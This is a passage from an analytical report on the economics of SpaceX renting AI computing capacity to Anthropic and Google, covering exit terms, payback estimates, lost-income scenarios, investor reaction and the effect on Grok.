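Trouble at other suppliers would also help SpaceX. If, as Musk wrote in October, lenders have stopped financing many data center companies, some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered will come late or not at all. Anthropic would then have to keep renting from SpaceX, even at a high price.

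### Why Google rents chips it could make itself

Google's stated reason for the deal, a temporary shortage of capacity for Gemini Enterprise, is plausible. Google's cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter, up 103% in a year, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Google can't expand its own capacity that quickly, because it has to order chips and build data centers long before customers arrive. SpaceX promised a large block of GPUs within four months.

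Google has also promised many of its own chips to other companies. Its cloud deal with Anthropic reportedly covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. So Google is selling computing power to Anthropic while renting it from SpaceX. This makes sense if Google earns enough from the extra customers to cover the rent it pays SpaceX. Some cloud customers write their software for Nvidia chips. Google could put them on the rented GPUs and save its TPUs for Gemini, though it didn't say in its statement that it would.

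Google needs much less from SpaceX than Anthropic does. At SemiAnalysis' implied rate, 110,000 Blackwells use about a quarter of a gigawatt, at most 7% of the capacity that Google and Broadcom have agreed to supply to Anthropic alone. Google already has the engineers and software to move work between chips, and could spread that work across data centers around the world. It could probably leave in April 2027 if it wanted to.

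Google's growing chip output makes it easier for Google to leave SpaceX but doesn't guarantee that it will, because much of the new output already has a buyer. Zinner reports that Anthropic, besides its existing orders, has committed to TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and that Google is one of the suppliers. Google will have spare TPUs only if it makes them faster than its customers order them.

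Anthropic's decision could also affect Google's. If Anthropic moves work from SpaceX to Google's TPUs, Google will have fewer chips for Gemini and more reason to keep renting from SpaceX. That would fit Musk's unconfirmed claim that Google wants more capacity.

In the longer run, Google seems to be planning for far more computing power than SpaceX supplies. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. Even a small part of that, if spent on chips and data centers, would far exceed the $28.5 billion that Google could still pay SpaceX.

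### Alphabet's stakes in both companies

Alphabet owns part of both SpaceX and Anthropic. At the end of September it held about 555 million SpaceX shares, the largest holding in its $88.3 billion portfolio of listed shares, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). Bloomberg had estimated the stake at about 5% of SpaceX, but it is probably a little lower now because SpaceX has since sold new shares.

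Alphabet's stake in Anthropic is probably worth more. The State of AI, which isn't a strong source, put the stake at roughly 14% in June. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share sale in November, that would be worth $210 billion. The new shares would have reduced Google's percentage slightly unless it used its option to buy more alongside the offering. An agreement with Anthropic caps Google's stake at 14.99%, although Google can waive the cap.

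These holdings give Google little direct control. Its Anthropic shares carry no votes, as Cape Fear Advisors note, and it can't outvote Musk with its stake of about 5% in SpaceX. So Google can't order Anthropic to leave SpaceX, or order SpaceX to keep its prices down.

Alphabet's stake in SpaceX could still give Google a reason to stay. If SpaceX's shares fell by 10% because Google left, Alphabet would lose up to $8.8 billion on paper, equal to nearly ten months of Google's rent. Losses on the stake already reduced Alphabet's third-quarter earnings by 55 cents a share (Ehsan, 2026, *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*). But if Google no longer needed the chips, leaving would save it $920 million a month in cash, and few companies would keep paying that much to support the price of shares they own.

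Google has more to gain from Anthropic leaving. It could sell Anthropic more computing power, and its stake in Anthropic would gain value if the switch cut Anthropic's costs.

### Whether the two customers can keep paying

Google can easily afford the rent. Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion and net profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, and Google's full fee is $2.76 billion a quarter, or about 2% of that revenue.

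The rent is a much heavier burden for Anthropic. Its full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter equals 55% of its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Rijo's figures suggest that without the donation charges Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the rent to SpaceX.

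Anthropic also has a lot of cash. It had about $131 billion before it went public, according to Mowshowitz. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 and agreed to sell 956 million of them. The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million from the company, as Anthropic (2026) announced two days later. This raised $91.6 billion for Anthropic before fees, not counting a separate private sale. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported strong demand on the first day of trading, which should make it easier for Anthropic to raise more.

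The earlier cash and the money from the share sale total more than $220 billion, enough to pay SpaceX's full fee for about six years. But Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the year to September 2027. At that rate, the cash would last about three years if the company earned nothing.

The later years are less secure. Anthropic's total commitments are about four times its cash, and it must pay for them out of future revenue. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If many of them did, Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and its rent to SpaceX would be one of the few large bills it could stop paying within months. Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money before 2028, but if its growth stalls, it may well cut its spending on SpaceX first.

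## What SpaceX would lose if a customer left

If Anthropic left, SpaceX could plausibly lose between $6 billion and $18 billion of income in the first year, depending on how soon it found new tenants and what they paid. Its costs would hardly fall, because most of them are for chips and buildings it has already bought.

SpaceX could probably survive losing a customer if it slowed its expansion. Starlink is profitable, and Anthropic's rent may have roughly covered the cost of the chips it uses by the time it can leave. The bigger danger is the chips SpaceX plans to buy in 2027, which will cost several times as much as everything it has spent on AI so far.

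### What SpaceX spends and earns on AI

SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025, compared with $8 billion for Starlink and rockets combined, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. It has since spent more than that in each of two quarters.

| AI division, in billions of dollars | Capital spending | Operating profit or loss | Revenue from Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
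| 2025, full year | 12.7 | −6.4 | 0 |
| First quarter 2026 | 7.7 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 15.8 | −1.3 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.4 | About +1.0 (estimate) | 5.0 |

The third-quarter spending figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The AI division's profit is an estimate. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, as Gerut reports, and its Starlink division made $2.37 billion of that, which leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. Rockets lost $0.54 billion in the second quarter. If they lost about as much in the third, the AI division made roughly $1 billion.

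Without the $5.03 billion in rent from Customer B, almost certainly Anthropic, and with the same costs, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion in the third quarter instead of a profit. If Anthropic left while paying its full fee, SpaceX would lose nearly twice as much revenue.

### The costs that would continue

SpaceX pays for a chip at or near the start of its useful life, then spreads the cost over that life in its accounts. This yearly charge, called depreciation, continues whether or not anyone rents the chip.

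SpaceX's AI division lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter but had adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Adjusted EBITDA is a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation, interest, tax and some other items. The $2.4 billion difference is probably mostly depreciation. It averaged $1.3 billion a quarter in 2025 and will keep growing as new chips come into use.

SpaceX would save little on electricity from an empty data center compared with the rent it would lose. Running one gigawatt all year costs about $700 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anthropic's rent for roughly that much capacity is $37.2 billion.

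SpaceX may also spend more on AI in the fourth quarter than all the rent it can be sure of receiving. It told investors to expect $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending that quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If AI's share is the same as in the third quarter, it will get $29 billion to $34 billion. Anthropic and Google together are bound to pay only $16 billion to $25 billion from December onward.

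Some obligations don't appear in those spending figures. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX's unpaid bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX also obtained $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and other financing in the first half of the year. It will have to pay for all of this even if Anthropic leaves.

Musk said in October that he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 gigawatts in September. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the expansion would cost between $225 billion and about $362 billion in 2027 alone. The full $48 billion a year from Anthropic and Google would cover about a fifth of the lower figure.

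SpaceX could still drop some of these plans. It has announced $74 billion of data centers in Arizona and Texas, according to Ehsan's *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). The Arizona site, which Musk has named Colossus 3, could draw up to 6 gigawatts, and SpaceX estimates the necessary grid upgrades will cost $3.6 billion. SpaceX could abandon this site much more easily than one full of chips, because it hasn't been approved yet. The county isn't due to vote on it until 9 December, and the state's attorney general has asked for a delay, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

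By the spring of 2027, when Anthropic can first leave, SpaceX will have placed more orders and will have more buildings under construction. It has to order chips and power equipment many months before a tenant can use them, but it would get only 90 days' notice of a departure.

### The claim that a cluster pays for itself in a month

A 90-day exit would hardly matter, despite this mismatch, if SpaceX could recoup its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* concludes that it could, based on Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion a month and a widely repeated cost figure. It reports that an early draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt.

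The figure almost certainly excludes the cost of the chips. The confidential draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls it "data center construction costs" and compares it with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt. That is a normal price for a building with its power and cooling, but far too low if it also includes Nvidia's newest chips.

Estimates that do include chips are about ten times as high:

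- Epoch AI modeled the Memphis sites at $48.7 billion for 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 chips, as Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, reports. That is about $38 million per megawatt.
- Cape Fear Advisors get $22.5 million to $34.5 million per megawatt from SpaceX's own spending. The lower figure probably understates the cost, because it omits leased equipment and unpaid bills. The higher one overstates it, because it includes unfinished capacity.

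A rough check per chip gives the same answer. Epoch AI's numbers work out to about 520 chips per megawatt, so $2.7 million per megawatt would be about $5,200 for each chip and its share of the building. A Blackwell chip alone costs tens of thousands of dollars. It also rents for $10 an hour, or about $7,300 a month, which customers wouldn't pay if they could buy one for $5,200.

Morningstar's payback estimates are also slightly inconsistent. It claims a payback of "under a month" at the stated cost but 2.2 months at twice that cost, which implies 1.1 months at the stated cost.

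Correcting for the chips makes the payback period several times longer. The 2.2-month figure implies that Morningstar assumed about 510 megawatts of capacity. By Cape Fear Advisors' cost estimates, that capacity would cost between $11.5 billion and $17.6 billion, which Anthropic's original fee would take nine to fourteen months to cover. Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, says the company recovers new spending on computing power in less than a year, which is consistent with this range but on the optimistic side.

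SpaceX may have constructed its buildings for a quarter of the usual cost, but chips make up most of the total cost, so this saving shortens the payback period by only a few months.

### Whether the rent repays the chips before anyone leaves

A payback of nine to fourteen months is still very fast for equipment that should last several years, and Anthropic now pays more. This is the best argument that the short exit terms aren't dangerous for SpaceX. If the rent covers the cost of the chips before the customer can leave, any later income from the chips is a gain, even at a much lower price.

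By the time Anthropic can leave, it will probably have repaid at least about two thirds of what its computing capacity cost SpaceX, and possibly all of it, not counting SpaceX's bills for electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic will have paid roughly $9.5 billion to $12.5 billion for the months before December 2026 and $15 billion to $19 billion after that, or $24.5 billion to $31.5 billion in all. It probably rents about one gigawatt, which would have cost SpaceX between $22.5 billion and $34.5 billion on Cape Fear Advisors' figures, or about $38 billion on Epoch AI's.

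Google's position is similar. Its 110,000 chips need about a quarter of a gigawatt, and that much capacity would have cost $5.4 billion to $8.3 billion on Cape Fear Advisors' figures. Google must pay $5.5 billion between October and March, plus whatever it paid during the ramp-up. If SpaceX delivered fewer chips for a lower fee, both the cost and the rent would be lower.

SpaceX had also bought many of the chips Anthropic rents, including the older ones at Colossus, to train Grok. It would have owned them even without a tenant, and the rent has already earned back money that Grok probably wouldn't have.

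The argument is weaker for the chips SpaceX is buying now. Cape Fear Advisors describe SpaceX as a bridge for customers who are still building their own data centers. Each batch of chips may pay for itself in about a year, but SpaceX is putting the rent, and a lot of borrowed money, into the next, larger batch. If Anthropic left just as that batch arrived, SpaceX would have to find customers for both batches, probably while prices were falling, and the rent it had already collected on the old chips wouldn't cover the cost of the new ones.

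### How much income a departure would cost

The income SpaceX would lose in the first year after a customer stopped paying depends on three numbers:

**Loss = V × P + (12 − V) × P × d**

P is the monthly fee, V is the number of months the capacity is unrented, and d is the price cut SpaceX must offer a new customer. The first part of the formula is the rent lost while the chips are idle, and the second is the rent lost to the price cut after a new customer takes over.

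For Anthropic, with three empty months and a 30% price cut, the sum is:

- Empty months: 3 × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion
- Lower rent afterward: 9 × $3.1 billion × 0.3 = $8.4 billion
- Total: about $17.7 billion, out of $37.2 billion

The table adds a milder case for Anthropic and one for Google. All three are illustrations, and none is a forecast.

| Illustration | Monthly fee | Months empty | Price cut | Income lost in the first year | Share of the year's rent |
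|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, severe | $3.1 billion | 3 | 30% | $17.7 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, mild | $3.1 billion | 1 | 10% | $6.5 billion | 18% |
| Google | $920 million | 2 | 17% | $3.4 billion | 31% |

The 17% figure for Google is the gap between what Google pays and what its chips would rent for at late-November prices, if they are all B200s. The 30% figure for Anthropic is more pessimistic, because at those prices its chips would have rented for about as much as Anthropic pays. Parekh notes that SpaceX's November price cut only brought small customers down to what the two big ones already paid, so a replacement for Anthropic would pay 30% less only if market prices fell further.

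Three empty months is also fairly pessimistic. SpaceX could look for new tenants during the notice period, so V = 3 means a six-month search, though renting out so many chips could take even longer.

In the severe case, each extra month that the computing power goes unrented costs SpaceX another $2.2 billion, and each further ten percentage points of price cut costs $2.8 billion. Much of the loss could happen even if Anthropic stayed. If market rents fell by 30%, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless it got the same discount. Granting it would cost SpaceX $11.2 billion a year, and losing Anthropic would add only $6.5 billion to that. SpaceX therefore depends on the price of computing power at least as much as on keeping Anthropic.

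The formula measures lost revenue and leaves out anything SpaceX might earn by using the chips for Grok. It also treats the two customers separately. If both left because of a glut, SpaceX would have more chips to rent out in a weaker market, and would probably face longer vacancies and deeper price cuts than those in the table.

### What Starlink and launches would still cover

Starlink is the main reason SpaceX could survive the severe case. At its third-quarter pace, the division earns about $9.5 billion a year in operating profit, up from $4.4 billion in 2025.

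The launch business currently adds nothing to that. It lost $657 million in 2025, mostly because SpaceX spent $3.0 billion developing Starship, its new reusable rocket. Without that expense, it would have made about $2.3 billion. SpaceX could in theory cut the program, but it needs Starship to launch its next generation of Starlink satellites and, eventually, data centers in orbit.

Starlink's profit should cover the interest on SpaceX's debt. SpaceX owed $50.7 billion in 2025, according to figures from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that Gerut cites, and has since sold $25 billion of bonds. Even if it used none of that money to repay older loans, interest on $75.7 billion at an assumed 6% would be about $4.5 billion a year, roughly half of Starlink's profit.

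Starlink's profit would not pay for the expansion, however. In the third quarter, it would have covered only about a seventh of AI spending. SpaceX used $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, twice its revenue, Peers notes in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. At the end of September, it had $51.3 billion in cash, as well as securities it could sell. The cash alone would cover the capital spending planned for the fourth quarter, but not another quarter at that level.

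SpaceX will need to borrow or sell shares whether or not its customers stay. Gerut reports that analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to raise more money just as lenders were losing confidence in its main source of growth. It would more likely cut back its building plans than fail to pay its bills.

### How investors and analysts value the rentals

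At the closing price of $133.35 on 23 November, SpaceX's 13.6 billion shares were worth about $1.81 trillion. Even if Anthropic and Google stayed until 2029, their remaining payments would total nearly $140 billion, or 8% of that value. Losing the two contracts wouldn't by itself destroy much of SpaceX's value.

But investors are paying for a much larger rental business than the present one. In the SemiAnalysis report *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) argue that SpaceX can build around 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and they count 3.6 gigawatts already under construction. They had earlier written that 10 gigawatts would make possible more than $300 billion of revenue a year, about eight times Anthropic's full rent. If Anthropic, the largest existing tenant, left, investors would have good reason to doubt that SpaceX could find enough customers to reach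 that revenue.

Morningstar is more cautious. It called the Anthropic contract and the low building costs the best evidence that SpaceX's AI plans had "commercial substance", but thought the company's finances still fell far short of its ambitions. The AI division had a cash shortfall of $14 billion in 2025, while Starlink produced nearly all of the company's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. The low building costs don't include the chips, so that part of Morningstar's evidence is weaker than it thought.

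Investors have worried about the spending at least since August. SpaceX's second-quarter revenue beat forecasts by almost $1 billion, but its shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2026) reported. The shares had already fallen by about half from their June peak of $211. Analysts had expected $48.7 billion of capital spending for the year, while SpaceX was spending at an annual rate of $73.5 billion. Analysts then raised their forecasts for both profit and spending, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). SpaceX's fourth-quarter plans will bring its capital spending for 2026 to more than $80 billion.

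The share price is weak evidence of how investors judged the *New York Times* report of 23 November. SpaceX's shares rose 4.35% that day, but the whole market was rising, and the investment bank Jefferies had just recommended the stock with a target price of $210, as Ehsan notes. The report also contained little new about the contracts, because Anthropic had published its fee and the exit terms four weeks earlier.

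SemiAnalysis' warning about falling chip rents came the next day, and AI stocks dropped sharply. CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out GPUs, each lost 11%, and Nvidia lost nearly 6%, according to a report in The Information that Parekh quotes. Other news also moved Nvidia's shares that day. But CoreWeave's shares fell even though most of its customers are on multi-year contracts, so investors don't seem to regard a long contract as full protection against a glut.

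## What renting to rivals does to SpaceX's own AI

SpaceX is still trying to build a leading AI model, but now that it rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, using chips for Grok means giving up potential rental income. Musk now wants engineers to justify the chips they use, and SpaceX has cut several Grok projects since September. It is still investing heavily in coding tools, where it competes most directly with Anthropic.

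### What Musk told his staff

According to 凤凰网's summary of the *New York Times* report, which drew on three insiders and internal messages, Musk told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. He posted figures showing this in a group chat with several hundred of the company's AI engineers. In August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some engineers explain in the chat every week why they needed their GPUs. He warned that he might fire anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind, and called such waste a betrayal of the team.

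Musk told staff that the most important measure is how much money each chip earns, not a model's benchmark scores, Faisal reports. He added that AI companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power.

凤凰网's summary includes no response from Musk or SpaceX. Later that week, Musk posted about chip rents and how much more capacity his rental customers wanted.

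In August, Musk told the staff of Cursor, the coding startup SpaceX had just bought, that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) attributes this account to The Information, which spoke to five insiders. The account is easier to believe because Musk had publicly called Anthropic the leader in AI in July.

Musk probably meant the name of the group chat as a taunt. It could describe a policy, but at the time he was threatening to fire people for wasting chips that SpaceX needed to catch up.

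### Where Grok stands and what it earns

Grok lacks paying customers more than it lacks ability. In August, Grok 4.6 came close to the best models on a widely used index. But in November Mike Nicolls, who runs SpaceX's AI division, repeatedly told staff at a meeting that the company trailed Anthropic, 凤凰网 reports. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, also doesn't consider Grok a market leader, and says SpaceX earns far more from renting out computing power.

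Grok had 117 million monthly users in the spring, according to a summary of SpaceX's prospectus on daily.dev. The analyst Chkaiban estimated in May that it brought in less than $1 billion a year, which would be under $9 per user.

SpaceX doesn't publish Grok's revenue, but its accounts set some limits. In 2025 the AI division earned $1.36 billion from everything except advertising, according to figures compiled by jmaietta. For the third quarter of 2026, a ceiling can be worked out by subtraction:

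- The AI division's revenue was $7.56 billion, of which $5.03 billion almost certainly came from Anthropic. That leaves $2.53 billion.
- Reflection AI's rent was $0.45 billion, and advertising would have been about $0.46 billion at its 2025 average. That leaves about $1.6 billion.

The $1.6 billion also includes Cursor's revenue after the purchase and probably Google's reduced fee, so Grok earned less, probably much less. Even the full amount is only a third of Anthropic's rent.

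### Revenue per chip as a rule for decisions

Musk's measure counts opportunity cost. A GPU that trains or runs Grok can't earn rent at the same time, so the lost rent is part of Grok's cost. At $10 per GPU-hour, within the range SpaceX was asking for small Blackwell clusters in November, SpaceX forgoes $7,300 a month for each GPU it uses for Grok.

Suppose SpaceX trains a new model on 50,000 GPUs for 100 days, and then uses 10,000 GPUs to run it for a year:

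- Rent forgone during training: 50,000 × 2,400 hours × $10 = $1.2 billion
- Rent forgone while running the model: 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $10 = $876 million
- Income the model must bring in to match the rent: about $2.1 billion

These chip numbers are invented, but the result shows why Grok does poorly by this measure. The new model would have to earn more than twice Chkaiban's upper estimate of Grok's yearly income.

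In this example, the model earns nothing during its 100 days of training, so a manager who compared only current income would rent out all 50,000 chips. The manager would do the same with every later model, however profitable it might have become. The rule works only if it includes the income SpaceX expects later, which nobody can predict well for a model still in training.

The rule has other gaps:

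- It assumes that a tenant is waiting. If SpaceX couldn't rent out a chip, using it for Grok would cost almost nothing beyond electricity.
- It treats the rent as fixed, although SpaceX might have to lower its prices to rent out many more chips.
- It ignores the value of having a use for the chips if rents collapse. A successful Grok would give SpaceX one.
- It doesn't count the harm to SpaceX when a rival uses the chips to improve its own products.

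Ehsan concludes that, by revenue per GPU, SpaceX's best move may be to help its rivals win. That is true only while Grok earns so little. At $10 per GPU per hour, a gigawatt of Blackwells would rent for about $40 billion a year, less than half of what SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI or Anthropic can earn by running their own models on the same capacity. If SpaceX had a model that sold as well as Claude, it would earn more per GPU by running that model than by renting out its chips.

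### Which projects SpaceX has cut

The cuts began in September, when SpaceX shut down the AI girlfriend project that Musk had promoted. The project offered animated characters that users could talk to, including one called Ani that undressed on request.

In the fall SpaceX moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla that was meant to train Grok to do office work. Early on, the team had the AI play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*. The team didn't meet Musk's expectations, 凤凰网 reports, and the Tesla engineers moved to work on Grok's core model and coding abilities.

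The largest known cut came in November, when SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* first reported. The tool is still available, and a few employees remain to keep it running, according to 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工*. Nicolls told staff in a memo that the change would align the division's structure and resources with its main business priorities.

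None of these reports shows that SpaceX cut a project so it could rent chips to Anthropic or Google. 钛媒体 reports that resources are going to coding tools and to Grok Bot, an AI agent, so the cuts look more like an effort to focus on products that businesses pay for. The rentals probably still influenced the cuts, because Musk could compare each project with the rent its chips would earn.

### Why Colossus was hard to use for Grok

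SpaceX's first rental deal hurt Grok less than the deal's size suggests, because SpaceX had trouble using those chips itself. In June, Bloomberg reported that delays had hampered efforts to connect Colossus to two other data center sites more than ten miles away. Constantin adds that Colossus had an aging network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations, while the newer sites use only Blackwells.

Such problems hamper training far more than the answering of users' requests, which was what Anthropic mainly wanted the site for.

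The *New York Times* also reported that xAI used less than half of Colossus's computing power in 2025. Several executives advised Musk to rent out the rest, but he refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. Musk had predicted in December 2025 that xAI would have more compute than everyone else combined, even though it was leaving much of its existing compute unused.

Parekh cites a much lower figure, 11% utilization, against 40% or more at other AI companies. This appears to be *model FLOPs utilization*, a different measure that compares the useful calculations in a training run with the most the chips could theoretically perform. The figure suggests that the chips xAI did use were working inefficiently. It doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle, because even well-run companies get nowhere near 100%.

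Constantin writes that SpaceX rented out Colossus because it couldn't make the site work for Grok, not because it had spare capacity. Both can be true, since any chips SpaceX couldn't use well were spare capacity. The technical problems also explain only the first deal, because Anthropic's later contracts and probably Google's cover newer chips that SpaceX could have used for Grok.

### Whether SpaceX is giving up on leading models

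One interpretation is that SpaceX has accepted that it can't win with Grok and is shifting to renting out computing power. Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, says the capacity is available because Grok hasn't impressed, and that renting it out is good in the short run but a weaker business in the long run, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks xAI is "temperamentally and economically" ill-suited to competing over models. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) quotes him and argues that Musk's real strength is building physical systems quickly.

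The project cuts fit the view that SpaceX is retreating from its own AI work, but its purchase of Cursor and its release of two new versions of Grok in July and August make that unlikely. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, more than Anthropic and Google will pay in rent in a year, and Pearl reports that the purpose was to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

SpaceX's prospectus presented both developing its own models and renting out computing power as parts of its AI business. According to *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026), the prospectus described rockets and satellites as supporting that business and included plans to expand Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. The market research firm IDC (2026) similarly argued in May that Colossus was valuable partly because it could be used for more than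 developing SpaceX's own models.

In August, SpaceX's management expected cloud services to remain the largest contributor in the near term, according to S&P Global (2026), and Musk expected to use only about 10% of the company's computing power to train Grok. But if SpaceX reaches 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, 10% will be 1.3 gigawatts, almost as much as the 1.4 gigawatts SiliconANGLE reported for the whole company in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX could then rent out most of its chips and still train Grok with far more computing power than it uses now.

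SpaceX warned in its prospectus that renting chips to competitors could make its operations more complex, 凤凰网 reports.

In late May, Musk described the Anthropic deal as a short-term use of spare capacity. The half-used Colossus site supports that description, as does his claim that SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus II.

By November, SpaceX was no longer just renting out spare computing power. Anthropic's monthly bill had more than doubled, and SpaceX was planning new data centers far larger than Grok seemed to need. Musk also said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. That would be about ten times what Anthropic probably rents now.

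The evidence fits the second reading best. SpaceX started by renting out chips it couldn't use well, found that the rent far exceeded Grok's income, and now adds computing power mainly for tenants, though it still wants a leading model of its own.

### What each side can do to the other

The rent gives SpaceX money to compete with the companies that pay it. At Anthropic's full fee of $37.2 billion a year, SpaceX would collect more than the price of Cursor in under two years, though it has to spend much of the money on more chips.

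Anthropic initially wanted the chips it rents from SpaceX mainly to run Claude, including Claude Code, which xAI had failed to match. SpaceX is therefore helping Anthropic serve the same programmers it hopes to win over with Grok and Cursor. The chips help Google less, because Google needs them much less.

SpaceX could also use its right to leave against Anthropic. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, some of Anthropic's other suppliers wouldn't be ready in time, and Claude's users could face tighter limits again.

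But SpaceX might not gain much from this. Customers who left Claude would probably go to OpenAI or Google before Grok, so SpaceX would lose rent and mostly help other rivals. It would make more sense for SpaceX to threaten to leave in order to raise the price, though that threat will weaken as Anthropic's other data centers open.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Elon Musk, Kingmaker* overstates Musk's power when it compares him to a player who can't win a game but can still decide who does. SpaceX could slow Anthropic down for some months, but it rents to two of the leading competitors, and both have larger sources of computing power on the way.

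Another worry is that SpaceX might learn from its tenants. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) points out that SpaceX's engineers can learn how to run data centers for a customer like Anthropic. The article also raises the risk of *distillation*, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to copy its abilities. During his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said AI companies generally do this to one another.

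Distillation is a poor reason to worry about the lease, however, because a company can do it through ordinary user accounts, without owning the computers the model runs on. Owning them might let SpaceX learn other things, such as how much capacity Anthropic uses and when. The contracts presumably limit what SpaceX may look at, but neither company has published them.

### What Musk's July promise is worth

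In July, Musk replied on X to a post about whether he could "kill" Anthropic. He wrote that he "would never cut them off" in a way that seriously harmed the company, even though it was a rival (*'I was clearly wrong'*, 2026). He also wrote that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026).

Musk offered some evidence of his good intentions: Tesla promised in 2014 not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith, and later opened its charging network to other carmakers. He also said SpaceX launches rivals' satellites without overcharging them. Begeek, which lists these examples, gives his lawsuit against OpenAI as a counterexample.

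The closest parallel is SpaceX's business of launching satellites for competitors, because there too it sells them something they need and has a reason to keep their business. But launch customers don't usually depend on SpaceX every hour of the day, whereas Claude's users do when their requests run on SpaceX's chips.

Musk promised only that he wouldn't end the lease in a way that hurt Anthropic badly. He could give 90 days' notice and argue that he had kept his word. His post on X is also unlikely to bind SpaceX, and the contract clearly lets the company leave.

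Once the initial period is over, SpaceX can end its agreement with Anthropic by giving notice, without penalty. Cutting Anthropic off suddenly would probably have contractual consequences, as Begeek argues.

Musk's behavior since July is mildly reassuring for Anthropic, because his opinion of the company hasn't stopped him from doing business with it so far. In November he mocked its fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), but by then SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic far more capacity.

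Anthropic's rent probably protects it better than the promise does, as long as SpaceX would struggle to replace that income. In a severe shortage of computing power, SpaceX could quickly find another tenant, and Anthropic would have nowhere else to go. Anthropic would need the promise most during such a shortage, which is also when Musk warned in May that SpaceX might want its chips back.
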